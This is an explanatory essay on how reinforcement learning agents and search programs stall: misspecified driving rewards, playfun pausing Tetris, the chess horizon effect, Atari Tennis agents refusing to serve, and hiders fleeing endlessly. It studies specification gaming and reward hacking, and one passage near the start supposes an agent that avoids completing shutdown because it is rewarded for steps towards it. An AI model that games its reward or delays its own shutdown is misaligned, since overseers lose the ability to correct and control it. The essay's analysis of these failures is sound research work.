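Suppose the proxy reward is the same except that the instrumental goal gives x instead of −1. Moving on then averages (x + 20)/17 per step and staying averages x, so staying is better once x is above 1.25. The end goal gives far more reward per visit, but an agent that stays collects the smaller reward on every step. If the designer sets the reward at 1.3 for the instrumental goal and 20 for the end goal, the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, and the true average falls from 1.12 to −1. If ε is 1/100, a round takes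 102 steps, and an x of about 0.2, one hundredth of the end goal's reward, is enough to make staying better.

The paper's own measure of the mixture is slightly different. It blends the true reward with the *value* of each state, meaning the future reward, above the long-run average, that a perfect agent can expect from there:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives the exact condition under which staying at the instrumental goal is best. The condition holds when β exceeds about 13% for M = 20 and ε = 1/15, and when β exceeds about 1% for M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value in the proxy, however small, the worst policy is optimal for some large M and small ε.

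The proof covers only this example, and they expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real rewards. They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. The agent cannot return often to high-reward states, and it can return often to states that give little reward themselves but lead to high reward. A game that ends when the agent wins has the first feature in an extreme form, because the agent can win only once. Surviving has the second, since it leads to a win, gets no reward under the intended objective and can go on indefinitely. This is why a bonus of only 0.01 per step could outweigh a reward of 1 for winning.

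Designers can write such a mixture by hand, but it also appears when an algorithm learns the reward from people's choices. In the usual method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that the preferred clip contained more reward. If the person prefers a clip because of where it is heading, this assumption is wrong, and the algorithm credits the states in the clip itself. Marklund and colleagues point to an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

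They also describe a hypothetical case in which a person wants the agent to shut down. If the agent is rewarded for steps towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. It would stall even if finishing carried no penalty and staying active had no general advantage.

### Crashing, standing idle and arriving

Self-driving cars face the same choice between a risky attempt and doing nothing. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of three trips: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that arrives safely. They assumed that any stakeholder would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of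 the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017 gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route has therefore already earned about 500, which ranks the crash above staying parked. The reward that Wang and colleagues used in 2020 produces the same ranking because it penalises the car on every step for missing a target speed, which gives a parked car an extremely low return. Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections, used one of the two rewards that ranked the trips correctly. It subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and gives 1 for getting across.

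| Reward | Crash halfway | Stand idle | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

These figures rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, though Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same rankings.

When a reward puts standing idle between the other two, they calculate the chance of success at which it is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Their formula is the stalling threshold, with arrival as the win, the crash as the loss and the parked car as the unfinished game. For the intersection reward,

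p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.83

A car that gets across in fewer than 83% of its attempts earns more by standing still until the time limit. A car that crashes in one of every ten attempts earns more by driving, though no passenger would accept that crash rate. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 to be. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and they say that real safety standards should not apply to it.

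A higher penalty for crashing would correct this, but it would also make the car more likely to stand still. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 raises the intersection threshold to about 98%. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that an agent facing a severe penalty may correctly learn that it does not yet drive safely enough, stop moving, and never gain the experience it needs. They answer that designers can start from a better policy or raise the penalty gradually during training. They add that the true reward should not depend on how well the current agent drives.

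The training procedure can also hide the penalty for standing still. Cai and colleagues (2019) subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every tenth of a second a car spent on the road, so a car that waited the full 120 seconds would get a return of −120. But they didn't use runs that reached the time limit to update the learner's estimates, so it never learned from the longest waits.

The reward is misspecified in both tasks because its threshold differs from the designer's. People want a car to stay parked unless it is almost certain to arrive safely, so a threshold of 83% is too low. In the counter game, a threshold of 50% is too high if the designer wants wins, because the agent should then play on whenever it has any chance of winning. Anyone can check for this mismatch before training an agent on the reward.

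When unwanted behaviour has already appeared, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the estimated return of the observed run with that of the same run, changed only enough to remove the behaviour. If the observed run scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. For stalling, this means comparing the return from the stalled game with the average return from playing it out. They also object that people who use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective. This defence is fair for an agent that waits with a 40% chance of winning, but not for one that waits at four counters.

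## Search programs that put off a loss: Tetris and the horizon effect

Murphy wanted one method that could play many games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console of the 1980s, without knowing their rules, so he did not write a reward for Tetris. Instead, a program called learnfun derives a measure of progress from the recorded game, and a second program, playfun, does the search.

### Progress as a list of bytes

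The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games usually store important facts at fixed locations. In Super Mario Bros., for example, one byte holds the number of lives, another the world and another the level. Learnfun does not use the picture or the sound, and it is based on the assumption that winning always consists of some value going up.

One byte is seldom enough to measure progress. When the player finishes the fourth and last level of world 1, the level number drops back to 1 even though the player has advanced to world 2. Murphy therefore compares lists of bytes *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words. The first byte decides which of two moments is further along in the game, the second matters only if the first is tied, and so on.

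Suppose the memory had only three bytes and the recording only five frames:

| Frame | World | Level | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Learnfun works from numbered memory locations, without labels for what they hold. The first byte in its list must never fall and must rise at least once. The world byte qualifies, but the level byte falls between frames 4 and 5, and the position byte falls twice. Once the world is in the list, only the steps on which it stays the same matter, and these run from frame 1 to frame 4. The level never falls on those steps and rises on one of them, so it can go next. The position rises on the two remaining steps, where world and level are both tied, so it goes last. Under the finished list, ⟨world, level, position⟩, every frame ranks above the one before it.

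Now suppose a fourth byte counts frames. It rises at every step, so learnfun could put it first, since it picks at random among the bytes that qualify. No ties would remain, so learnfun could add no more bytes, and the list would measure only elapsed time.

Learnfun makes 50 lists from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart, to limit the damage from a bad list. It scales each list's values to run from 0 to 1 and sets the list's weight to its value at the end of the recording minus its value at the start. Murphy describes the ideal list as one that begins at its lowest value, ends at its highest and climbs steadily in between, a description that a clock fits exactly.

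### How playfun chooses buttons

Learnfun also cuts the recorded button presses into chunks of ten frames, which Murphy calls *motifs*. Playfun builds most of its forty candidate futures by stringing motifs together at random, using the common ones more often. A simpler version tried all 256 combinations of the eight buttons on each frame and kept whichever scored best on the next frame. At best, Mario twitched in place, because a single frame of input rarely affects progress so soon.

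In the final version, playfun tries each possible choice for the next ten frames and runs all forty futures from the resulting state. It compares the memory at the end of each future with the memory at the start, and scores the choice using the futures in which the lists go up. Murphy justifies this optimistic scoring on the grounds that the program will control its own later moves, so it can follow a good future and ignore the bad ones. After each round, playfun drops the five worst futures and replaces another seven with altered copies of the best.

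Counters that rise with time caused trouble well before Tetris. During development, the weight of the motif "press no buttons" sometimes grew until every future consisted of waiting. Murphy explains that waiting usually improves some of the lists a little, because frame counters keep rising, as does the music cursor, the byte that tracks how far the music has played. He responded by capping the weights and keeping some futures completely random. These changes altered the search but left the frame counters and music cursor in the objective.

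### What happened in Tetris

In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces of four squares each into rows. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. Murphy ran playfun on Tetris with the settings developed for Super Mario Bros.

The program spent several seconds going in and out of the menu before it started a game. Murphy judged its piece placement to be worse than random, and it never completed a row. He tentatively suggests that each placed piece earns a few points, which probably looks like progress, so the program had a reason to place pieces quickly instead of packing them together. An empty row also takes at least three pieces to fill, and the longest future the program considered covered only about thirteen seconds, so the points for a full row may often have come too late to be counted.

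As the screen filled up, the play began to look slightly more like Tetris, probably because some of the futures playfun searched now reached the end of the game. Playfun paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and never unpaused. Murphy calls this the only cleverness in the performance and adds, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play," echoing the film *WarGames*.

The motifs included the start button because the recorded player had to press it to get through the menus of Tetris. During play, the same button pauses the game.

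Murphy did not measure why pausing scored best. He suggests that in another game, Bubble Bobble, paused states "probably look like modest progress" because bytes such as the music cursor keep advancing. The same may well be true of Tetris, since the lists that learnfun derived for it seem to include frame counters that rise smoothly throughout the recording. Losing starts a new game, which presumably resets the score and lowers the values in other lists. Staying paused would then score slightly higher over time, while unpausing would lower the score.

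This calculation does not penalize losing itself. Early in Bubble Bobble, the same program wasted its lives because dying looked like a fast way to reach the corner where the character reappears. In the third level of Super Mario Bros., Mario jumped straight into the first pit. Murphy believes this was the best future available, since the objective did not include lives and going back one screen lowered it only slightly.

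### Why "reward hacking" is a poor fit

Kotaku, a video games site, reported that the AI paused "to prevent itself from ever losing". *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, lists it as "Tetris pass" and gives much the same explanation. The program, playfun, found the pause while searching a few seconds ahead in a single game. It never trained on a reward, although people often retell the story as one about a reinforcement learning agent that learned to pause.

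Someone who treats the lists as a proxy reward, and so calls the pause reward hacking, has to place the design mistake in Murphy's general procedure, which treats a clock like a score when both go up during the recording. Murphy never decided to reward the passing of time. The speedboat's designers made a similar mistake when they chose a reward by hand, assuming that points and progress around the course would go together.

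After the speedboat case, OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one way to avoid specifying a reward directly. Most people would finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would try to finish too. Murphy's method also starts with a demonstration, but it extracts a measure from the demonstration and maximises that, so it can act differently from the person wherever the measure allows. An agent that copied the person's action in each situation would press start in the menus but not in the middle of a game.

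The definition of specification gaming from Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind fits better, though the program had hardly found a way to score highly. It had played badly by both its own measure and Murphy's, and pausing only kept its position from getting worse.

### The horizon effect

Chess programs were putting off losses decades earlier, for a different reason. They had to stop searching and score a position before the game was over. Programmers measure the depth of a search in half-moves, each a single move by one side. Berliner (1973) coined the term *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* for the errors that occur when the way a program scores positions interacts badly with its rule for stopping the search.

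Suppose White's knight has no escape and Black can take it next move. White also has three pawns, each of which can advance and make a threat so serious that Black has to take the pawn before the knight. The program plays White, looks two half-moves ahead (its own move and Black's reply), and then counts 3 points for a knight and 1 for a pawn.

| Turn | Balance before the move | Score if White lets the knight go | Score if White gives up a pawn |
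|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
| 4 | −3 | −6 | No pawn left |

On each of the first three turns, giving up a pawn appears to save the knight, because it delays Black's capture of the knight until just after the second half-move. White ends up six points down instead of three. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe the same "tailspin", in which a program gives up pawn after pawn and loses the knight anyway.

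Looking further ahead helps less than one might expect. At four half-moves, the program finds a line that gives up two pawns for a score of −2. This is better than the −3 for losing the knight, so it starts giving pawns away. It lets the knight go on the third turn, when only one pawn is left, and finishes five points down. At six half-moves, the two choices score the same. The program has to search eight half-moves ahead to find that the pawns cannot save the knight.

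A later loss counts for less for an agent with a discount factor, but this program gains nothing from the delay, and its predicted score is wrong.

### Berliner's trapped bishop

Programmers already knew that counting pieces in the middle of an exchange gives a misleading score, so their programs finished with a *quiescence search*, which follows up any remaining captures until the position is quiet. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, showed that the horizon effect still occurs with quiescence search.

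In his example, a black pawn is attacking White's bishop. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, which retells the example, remarks that any human player can see at once that the bishop is doomed. The program searches three half-moves and then follows up captures. It first tries retreating the bishop. Black advances another pawn, which traps the bishop, White makes some other move, and the capture search correctly finds that the bishop is lost.

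The program then searches a line in which White pushes a pawn at Black's knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, which is good for White, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop, which uses up the three half-moves. Black's next move would be the pawn advance that traps the bishop, but the capture search leaves it out because it captures nothing. The program therefore scores the line as saving the bishop and losing only a pawn.

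One turn later, the threat is still there, so the program delays it again by giving up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position. He called this the negative horizon effect, in which a program creates diversions that "ineffectively delay an unavoidable consequence".

There is also a *positive* horizon effect, in which a program takes a small advantage within its search depth and gives up a larger one it could have had later. If Murphy is right about why playfun stacked its pieces so badly, playfun made a similar mistake.

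One remedy in use at the time was to extend the best line by two half-moves and check that it still looked good. This catches the trapped bishop but misses threats that take longer to carry out. Berliner argued that moving the horizon could not solve the problem. He proposed applying the same rules to the main search and the follow-up search, or recording each danger the search finds and checking at the end whether it is still there. MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004), another set of course notes, lists three remedies: searching until the position is quiet, searching further below the chosen move, and deepening the whole search step by step until time runs out.

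These methods helped, though accounts differ on how soon. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 called the horizon effect "an unresolved defect of chess programs". The Irvine notes, from 1997, say that exploiting the effect used to be an easy way to beat computers.

### The objective or the search

Playfun also had a horizon. It simulated futures of at most 800 frames, so it could not have computed that a paused game lasts forever. It searched again every ten frames, and staying paused must have scored best each time. The chess program also chooses to delay again and again, but each delay loses a piece and the pieces run out, so its forecast that it will keep its bishop is wrong. Playfun could stay paused indefinitely without losing anything, so its short forecast that a paused game will not end stays true however long the pause lasts.

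One way to find the fault in each program is to keep its objective fixed and imagine a better search. A chess program with a better search would find that the bishop is lost either way and stop sacrificing material to delay the loss. Its objective, to win and to keep its pieces, doesn't need to change. The fault is in the search, which stops and scores a position before the danger has passed. An evaluation that counted a trapped bishop as already lost would also fix the problem, without a deeper search.

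In Tetris, a better search would have helped earlier in the game. Full rows earned points, and a program that searched far enough ahead to find those points would probably have stacked its pieces more sensibly and had less need to pause. Once the stack was near the top and the next piece would end the game, searching further ahead could only have confirmed that pausing was the best choice under those lists. At that point the fault is in the objective, which ranks a paused game above a finished one.

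Taking the clocks out of the lists might not correct it. A paused game would then show no progress, which is still better than a fall, just as an unfinished counter game worth 0 is better than a loss worth −1. The objective would have to treat an endless pause as no better than losing, and learnfun could not learn this from a recording in which the player never stalled.

Murphy disliked the idea of banning the start button and suggested letting playfun skip a turn, so that it could discard bad futures without pausing the game. That would suit Bubble Bobble, where a good future eventually turned up and the program went back to playing. In Tetris, if no good future existed, playfun would keep skipping turns, so it would still stall, but in its search rather than by pausing the game.

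## Trained agents that settle for not losing: Atari Tennis and hide-and-seek

Playfun never trained, so only its objective and its search could explain its pause. A program that learns by trial and error can also stall because it stopped trying to play before it had learned how.

### How a learner settles on doing nothing

In simplified tennis, the agent gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, and no point starts until it serves. Its table has one entry for serving and one for waiting, both starting at 0. The agent cannot yet hit the ball, so it loses the first point and the serving entry turns negative, while the waiting entry stays at 0. From then on the agent waits, except when it tries a random command, and each random serve loses another point and lowers the serving entry further.

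The low estimate is correct for an agent that cannot play. Only practice could raise it, but the agent practices only during rallies, and it has almost stopped starting them. Winning a point also takes several correct commands in a row. The Atari 2600 console's joystick allows 18 commands, so an agent choosing at random would produce a particular sequence of five about once in 1.9 million attempts.

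Let q be the share of opportunities at which the agent serves, and p its chance of winning a point. Its average return per opportunity is

q × (2p − 1)

| Chance of winning a point | Never serves | Serves one time in ten | Always serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.08 | −0.8 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Refusing to serve is a local optimum. If an agent that never serves improved its strokes, its return would stay at 0, so the learning algorithm would have nothing to reinforce. If it served more often without improving its strokes, its return would fall. An agent that made both changes could score far higher, but as in the counter game, playing gives a return above 0 only once the agent wins more than half the time.

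### Refusing to serve in Atari Tennis

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) describes software that turns Atari 2600 games into tasks for learning programs. The reward is usually the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. In Tennis, the agent plays one set against an opponent that the game controls. According to *Tennis*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for the current version, each point starts only when the agent presses the fire button to serve.

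The software can end an episode after a fixed number of frames, and Bellemare and colleagues explain in a footnote that a few games need this limit to end. Their example is Tennis, which an agent could play indefinitely "by refusing to serve". In their experiments they stopped every game after five minutes, or 18,000 frames. The limit keeps the experiment from running forever but doesn't discourage the refusal, because an agent that never serves scores 0 however long the episode lasts.

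The researchers tested five versions of a standard learning algorithm, which differed in how they represented the screen or the console's memory. Each version trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning, and the researchers repeated this procedure 30 times. They compared these versions with three simple players that did not learn and two search programs that could try out moves in a copy of the game.

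| Player | Average score in Tennis |
|---|---|
| Random commands | −24.0 |
| One command held throughout | 0.0 |
| One command held, with 5% random commands | −0.3 |
| Five learners | −0.2 to −0.1 |
| Breadth-first search | −23.8 |
| UCT search | 2.8 |

The scores for the two players that held a command are from the best command. The shortest possible set lasts six games of four points, so a player who loses every point scores −24. The random player scored about the same.

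The learners' scores near 0 probably came from refusing to serve rather than from evenly matched play. Bellemare and colleagues observe that an agent needs "fairly elaborate behaviour" to earn any positive reward in Tennis, while simple behaviour is enough to avoid negative reward. They also write that the player that took no action did best by "essentially refusing to play". They do not describe what the learners did on the court, so their refusal to serve is an inference from the scores, though a strong one.

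The simple players' scores also give a rough picture of the local optimum. Holding one command scored 0.0, mixing in a few random commands lowered the score slightly, and playing entirely at random lost everything. A learner that started from inaction and experimented at random would mostly have lowered its score.

The breadth-first search program lost almost every point, even though it could have scored 0 by doing nothing. It looked only about a third of a second ahead, so its search could not detect that serving led to a lost point several seconds later. An agent has to connect the serve with the later loss before it can learn to refuse to serve. The learning agents could make this connection. They chose 12 commands a second with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, so a point lost five seconds after the serve still counted as −0.94.

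UCT, the other search program, focused on the more promising lines of play and followed them up to five seconds ahead. It scored 2.8 under the same time limit and discount factor as the learners. The 2013 results therefore already included a player that did better by playing than it would have done by refusing to play.

### Later scores under the same rules of tennis

UCT could test its moves in an exact copy of the game, an advantage that a learner lacks. Later agents learned to win without such a copy. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) compares two of them. Agent57, from 2020, was the first program to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. MEME, which the paper introduces, is a successor that learns faster.

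| Agent | Frames of training | Average score in Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 1 billion | −18.34 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 23.40 |
| MEME | 200 million | 23.18 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 22.79 |

A score above 23 means the agent wins nearly every point. After a billion frames, or about 193 days of continuous play, Agent57 was still doing much worse than an agent that never served. In the simplified game, an agent has to go through a losing period like this one before it learns to win, and the learner that stops serving never gets through it.

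Agent57 and MEME had an incentive to keep playing even while losing, because in training they received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations in addition to the game's score. The bonus should shrink when a player stands still and sees much the same court, while rallies keep producing new positions. This is a plausible reason why Agent57 was still losing points after a billion frames instead of refusing to serve.

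In 2022, Kapturowski and colleagues let a game run for 30 minutes, compared with five in 2013, and Tennis was one of eight games on which they tuned their agent's settings. Their agents also had more experience than the 2013 agents, which trained for 5,000 five-minute episodes, or at most 90 million frames. These differences would matter in a ranking of learning algorithms, but the only question here is whether winning play exists and scores above 0. An agent that wins nearly every point would also be ahead after five minutes, and UCT was ahead within that limit.

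Because of the bonus, the later agents did not train on the game's score alone. But Kapturowski and colleagues took their reported scores from separate copies of the agent, which played without exploring, and counted only the game's own points. One of the 16 policies that MEME trained at once also gave the bonus no weight, although that policy learned from experience that the others had gathered. The results therefore prove that winning scores far higher than refusing to serve, but not that a better learner would have found winning play from the score alone.

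MEME's result did not depend on memorising a fixed sequence of moves, either. MEME still scored 22.65 after 200 million frames in a second set of experiments, in which the console randomly ignored some of its commands.

The score therefore did not make refusing to serve the best strategy. It gives about 24 for near-perfect play and 0 for refusing, which is the right order for anyone who wants a winning tennis player. But a reward that ranks the best behaviour correctly can still be very hard to learn from, and this one gave beginners no points for reaching the ball or returning it over the net.

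### Hiders that ran away

Endless retreat was a much better policy in a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI researchers built. Two teams of agents, hiders and seekers, trained against each other in a simulated space with boxes and ramps they could grab, move and lock in place. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which a game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of the game, and nobody gets a reward during that time. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite.

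The first versions of the hide-and-seek space had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards away from the seekers forever, holding the wall as a shield. With this strategy the hiders "would always win". Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only "in rare cases". Both accounts can be true if training seldom produced the strategy but it won whenever it appeared. The wall and the box may be the same kind of object, because some movable boxes were long and flat enough to serve as walls.

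If the early versions used the published scoring, a team that stayed behind its shield earned +1 on every scored step, for an undiscounted return of 144. No policy can earn more, whatever the discount factor. Hiders in a secure fort could earn the same, but only while the seekers could not get in. The seekers learned to climb into forts with ramps, and later to ride on top of boxes. Running away avoided these risks, so the hiders would have had no reason to stop even with better training.

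"Stalling" describes the hiders' behaviour only loosely. A tennis player who refuses to serve keeps the match from reaching a result, whereas these hiders stayed out of sight until time ran out, which is how hiders win.

The researchers wanted something else from the game. They hoped that competition would lead the two teams to invent one strategy after another, and in the most varied version of the space the teams went through six:

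1. The hiders ran and the seekers chased them.
2. The hiders built forts out of boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to get into the forts.
4. The hiders moved the ramps away and locked them.
5. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the forts.
6. The hiders locked the boxes before building.

OpenAI writes that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies, so surprising behaviour was welcome in itself. But in two simpler versions, with one agent on each team and no walls, the teams got through only two stages. The hiders ran away behind boxes, which earned them their reward but defeated the purpose of the experiment.

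To stop the original exploit, the researchers added walls around the space and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies on every step outside, a hider there loses ten times what it gains by staying hidden. Dharna and colleagues list the case under flaws in the environment but say it could equally go under flaws in the reward, because the researchers changed both. Krakovna and colleagues count the environment as part of the specification, so by their standard the hiders exploited a badly specified task.

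### Comparing a stall with the best known return

The two cases suggest comparing the return an agent gets by stalling with the highest return anyone has obtained from the same position, with the same reward, discount factor, time limit and opponent. If another policy does better, stalling is not the best policy under that reward, and the explanation has to include how the agent learns. If no known policy does better, stalling may be the best policy, and more training could make it more common.

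In Tennis, an agent that refuses to serve gets a return of 0. This is far below the best possible return, since UCT reached 2.8 and MEME exceeded 23. In hide-and-seek, a successful retreat already earns the maximum return, so no better player could improve on it.

A single result better than stalling shows that the reward does not favour stalling most, but the lack of one proves little, because everyone who has tried the game may have played it badly. Someone who saw only the learners' scores in 2013 could easily have concluded that nothing beats refusing to serve. The best available return also depends on the opponent. Tennis has a built-in opponent that does not learn, but when both sides are training, that return can change from week to week.

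Knox and colleagues suggested a different comparison, between the observed run and the same run changed just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour. For one of the 2013 learners, the changed run would be a match in which it served and then played as badly as before. Refusing to serve scores higher than that, so their check would point to a loophole in the reward. The check correctly shows that refusing raises this agent's score, while the best-known-return test checks whether refusing would still raise the score of a much better agent.

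Closing the loophole would probably not have made the 2013 learners win at Tennis, judging by their scores in Pong, another Atari game about returning a ball. A player that holds any single command throughout Pong loses, and the best such player scored −21.0. The five learners did only slightly better, scoring between −19.9 and −19.0, while UCT scored 21.0. The learners may have been about equally poor at both games but had a way to avoid losing only in Tennis.

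The test covers only the top of the ranking. The Tennis score also ranks refusing to play above losing narrowly, so the reward is still misspecified for a designer who would rather the agent play and lose than not play.

### Other agents that stood still

Bellemare and colleagues name two Atari games besides Tennis in which doing nothing outscored the learning agents, the basketball game Double Dunk and the action game Journey Escape.

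| Game | Best single command | Five learners | UCT search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.0 | −0.2 to −0.1 | 2.8 |
| Double Dunk | 0.0 | −23.2 to −13.1 | 24.0 |
| Journey Escape | 0.0 | −14,730.7 to −8,441.0 | 7,683.3 |

UCT scored well above 0 in both games, so inaction does not earn the most reward in either game. In Double Dunk, learning agents later caught up, and MEME scored 23.60 after 200 million frames. Agent57's score followed the same course as in Tennis, rising from −21.76 after a billion frames to 23.64 after 90 billion.

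The 2013 learners kept playing and losing in these two games, although doing nothing would have improved their scores enormously. A poor learner may not find even the safe option, and an agent that does find it has learned at least that playing loses it points.

The test is less conclusive for the NetHack agents that camped on the early levels and killed monsters. The game's final goal is to bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon back to the surface. Agents reach this goal so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues say that many of the high-scoring agents in the 2021 competition camped. Camping was therefore one of the most effective known ways to score in that competition, and there is no sign that these agents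 missed an option as obviously better as winning is in Tennis. A much stronger player might still score more by descending.

NetHack also shows why the obvious fix for Tennis might fail. Rewarding the agent for reaching the ball and hitting it back would give it something to learn from before it won a point, but it might then prolong rallies instead of winning them.

The bonus for unfamiliar situations has a similar weakness. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden (2024), who trained an agent to play the adventure game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing screens sufficiently different from earlier ones. The agent soon left the starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new screens. Whidden concluded that watching them satisfied the objective better than travelling did. If so, the fault was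 in the reward. The agent that refused to serve in Tennis, by contrast, would have scored higher by winning. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

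## What happens when the reward, the clock or the rules are changed

Whidden changed the Pokémon reward to fix the agent's behavior, but the change also tested what had been keeping the agent in town. Other fixes can test the cause of a stall in the same way, as long as someone compares what the agent does after the fix with the best it could do.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching program, shows why the comparison is necessary. An agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to a goal that gives +10, and each step subtracts 0.1. Two pits end the episode with a reward of −10, which students can edit. When Jueng changed the pit reward to +5, the agent finished in a pit in all ten training runs. It did the same in all ten runs at +20.

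The grid is small enough that Jueng could calculate the best policy for each setting. With a pit reward of +5, walking to the goal is still best, with a discounted return of 6.38 compared with about 4.0 for the nearest pit, but the agent kept falling into the pit before it could find the goal. At +20, ending in the pit is the best policy. The best policy changes at a pit reward of 7.774, but you can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether the reward is above or below that number. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking.

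### A price on every step

The obvious fix for stalling is a small penalty on every step, so that waiting lowers the agent's return. Suppose episodes are cut off at 1,000 steps, losing gives a reward of −1, and the learner ignores anything after the cut-off and does not discount. An agent in a lost position can stall until the cut-off or play on and lose after 50 steps. With a penalty of c per step, stalling returns −1,000c and playing on returns −1 − 50c. Playing on is better only if 950c is greater than 1, so the penalty must be above about 0.00105.

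The per-step penalty c also applies in games that the agent could win. A guaranteed win that takes 800 steps returns 1 − 800c, which is less than the −1 from deliberately losing at once if c is above 0.0025.

| Penalty per step | Stall to the cut-off | Play on, lose after 50 steps | Win after 800 steps | Lose at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.5 | −1.025 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 0.0015 | −1.5 | −1.075 | −0.2 | −1 |
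| 0.003 | −3 | −1.15 | −1.4 | −1 |

With a per-step penalty c between 0.00105 and 0.0025, the agent gives up lost games and still plays for the certain win. When a win is less certain, there may be no penalty that achieves both. If the agent has a 40% chance of winning a game that takes 800 steps either way, the expected return from playing is −0.2 − 800c, which is better than an immediate loss only when c is below 0.001. Any penalty large enough to stop the stalling would also make the agent give up this game.

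Discounting narrows the window for c further. At γ = 0.99, an agent that can wait forever accumulates at most 100c in discounted penalties, so losing is better than waiting only when c is above 0.01. But a win 800 steps away has almost no discounted value, so an immediate loss is better than that win once c passes about 0.010006.

Whether stalling is the best policy depends on the time limit as well as the penalty. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a similar condition for simulated pedestrians who should reach a goal using little energy. Standing still uses less energy per second than walking, so standing until the time limit can be the best policy. Walking at the most efficient speed is guaranteed to use less energy than standing only if the time limit is more than twice as long as the walk takes.

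The paper also proposes an extra penalty at the end for agents that have not arrived. One version bases this penalty on the remaining distance and the agent's speed, which it estimates from the agent's progress so far. The estimated speed needs a minimum value, because otherwise an agent that had moved away from its goal could receive a positive reward at the end.

A step penalty can also help an agent that learns poorly. In the table for simplified tennis, a penalty would lower the entry for waiting each time the agent waited, until serving looked no worse and the agent tried it again. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports a related effect in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a penalty of 1 per step, the agent got a signal from every move, and exploration no longer limited its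 learning. So an agent that stops stalling after a designer adds a step penalty may have been stuck in a local optimum. If a penalty well below the calculated threshold ends the stalling, the original reward probably didn't favour it.

### Agents that end the episode early

Agents also make the opposite error and end an episode to escape its penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) studies agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the training software turns this estimate into a reward. One common reward is log D, which is negative on every step.

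Jena and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds, including some where the agent could end the episode without succeeding. In one, the agent faces four doors of different colours. Opening any door ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Agents with the negative reward settled on poor policies in worlds of this kind. The researchers attribute this to *termination bias*, a tendency to end the episode as fast as possible to stop collecting negative rewards.

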